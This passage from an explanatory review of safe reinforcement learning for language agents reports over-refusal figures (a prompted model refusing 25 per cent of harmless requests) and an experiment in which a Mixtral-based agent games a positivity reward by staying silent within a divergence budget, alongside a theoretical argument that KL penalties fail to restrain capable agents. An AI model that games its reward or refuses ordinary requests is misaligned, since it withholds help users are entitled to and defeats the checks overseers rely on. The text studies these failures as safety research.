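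Constraints on actions become relevant again when language models act as agents. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) tests agents on clinical tasks, using two of the mechanisms described earlier. A mask removes actions that the environment does not allow, and constrained GRPO discourages costly behaviour among the rest. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies a similar Lagrangian version of GRPO to models that control robots from images and instructions.

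An alternative that needs no training is to instruct the model to decline harmful requests. In Han's tests, this cut harmful answers to 5.0 per cent on the held-out set and 12.4 per cent on HADES, about the same as training with the corrected budget. But the model then refused 25 per cent of harmless requests on one test set, compared with 4 per cent after training with the budget.

### Prompts that the training did not cover

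Han did not use HADES for training or for correcting the scores. On HADES, the trained model gave harmful answers 12.8 per cent of the time, compared with 48.4 per cent for the original model, so much of what it learned transferred. But 12.8 per cent is above the 10 per cent that the budget allowed on training prompts, so, as with robots, an unchanged policy can exceed its budget under harder conditions.

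Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose learning the constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour, so that an agent can adapt when the rules change. They test this in a grid of 25 rooms, described to the agent in sentences such as "You are in room (2, 1)". The agent must get from one corner to the opposite one without entering a dangerous room. After 100 rounds of training, a second room becomes dangerous.

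The table gives averages over ten trials. An episode can contain several violations, and success means reaching the goal within 50 steps without a violation. DistilBERT is a small language model. The other agents store their policies in a lookup table.

| Agent | Violations per episode: before | Violations per episode: after | Success: before | Success: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, learned constraint | 0.83 | 1.52 | 20.5% | 23.1% |
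| Table, hand-written constraint | 1.10 | 1.86 | 21.4% | 21.2% |
| Table, no constraint | 1.76 | 2.59 | 16.1% | 18.9% |
| DistilBERT, learned constraint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| DistilBERT, hand-written constraint | 0.08 | 0.04 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| DistilBERT, no constraint | 1.34 | 2.18 | 29.6% | 28.9% |

Chua and colleagues emphasise that the agent with DistilBERT had no violations, but it also failed to reach the goal in four out of five episodes. Zero violations alone don't show that a constraint works well, since an agent that never moved would also have none. With the hand-written constraint, the agent had very few violations and succeeded nine times out of ten. Among the table-based agents, the learned constraint led to fewer violations than no constraint, but its small advantage over the hand-written one is well within the variation between trials.

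The experiment provides little evidence about an unannounced shift, because training continued after the change with new examples that showed the new danger. The table-based agent's constraint is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each room, rather than a learned rule in words. The penalty on these probabilities has a fixed weight of 0.5. The position of the dangerous rooms is also unclear, because the paper's text and diagram don't match.

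### Can a divergence penalty restrain a capable agent?

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the divergence penalty may fail to restrain a capable agent. This matters if the cost model is unreliable on unusual responses, because the penalty, which discourages such responses, would otherwise seem a useful second safeguard.

Developers want the agent to behave like people they trust, but they can only measure its divergence from a base model that predicts what those people would do. The two divergences can be very different. Suppose the trusted people would never take a certain action, but the base model gives it a probability of 0.001 because it cannot rule it out. An agent that always takes the action has an infinite divergence from the trusted people, but its divergence from the base model is only ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats.

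The formal argument assumes an idealised base model, which weighs every computable hypothesis about human behaviour and favours those with short programs. It also assumes that the reward is flawed, so that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are dangerous. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the trusted people behave. There is a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and afterwards predicts a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
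2. The variant needs only a slightly longer program, because the reward, the event and the search for a good policy can all have short descriptions.
3. The past data cannot tell the two apart, since the event has not yet happened. The base model must therefore keep giving the variant some weight.
4. Once the event happens, an agent can follow the reward-seeking policy, and its total divergence from the base model stays below a limit set by the extra program length.

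If the variant is 20 bits longer than the original hypothesis, it keeps at least about a millionth of that hypothesis's weight. The total penalty for switching to it is roughly 14 nats, however long the agent then continues. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but whether training finds it depends on how capable the agent is. To see if anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used PPO to train an agent based on Mixtral, a large open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, the original Mixtral played the student, and the reward was the positivity of the student's replies.

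A fixed divergence penalty did not work well. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy that outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. The researchers therefore put a hard limit on the policy by building a network that could not exceed a total divergence of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earns a neutral reward of 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its divergence allowance early on to establish the silence, and continuing it required little more. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

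GPT-3.5 chose the original model's conversations over the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, empty replies were at least as common. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when its average divergence per token is small.

The experiment supports the claim that simple behaviour incurs little KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not confirm that the most rewarding policies are generally simple, and silence is very different from the dangerous strategies that concern them. The evidence comes from seven runs, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. The experiment also had no cost model, so it does not show whether penalising silence would have fixed the problem or led to another simple trick.

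One proposed solution is a more cautious base model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it, and the remaining probability goes to requesting help from a person. With high probability, an agent that stays close to this model is at least as close to the trusted people's behavior. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a model efficiently at the scale of a large language model.

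An agent limited to what people might do could be of little use for tasks that people cannot do. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit performance, though they still expect somewhat superhuman results. Critics would rather specify good and bad outcomes directly. Rewards, like imitation, become unreliable far from past examples, but they may stay reliable further out than imitation does, since a doctor can recognise a cure for malaria without being able to predict the steps that led to it.

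It might also help to measure divergence at several scales, for example by checking whether a summary of the conversation looks normal in addition to checking each token. A teacher who never speaks would stand out in a summary. This would need testing, because a predictive model might assign the summary of a strange conversation at least as high a probability as the summary of a good one.
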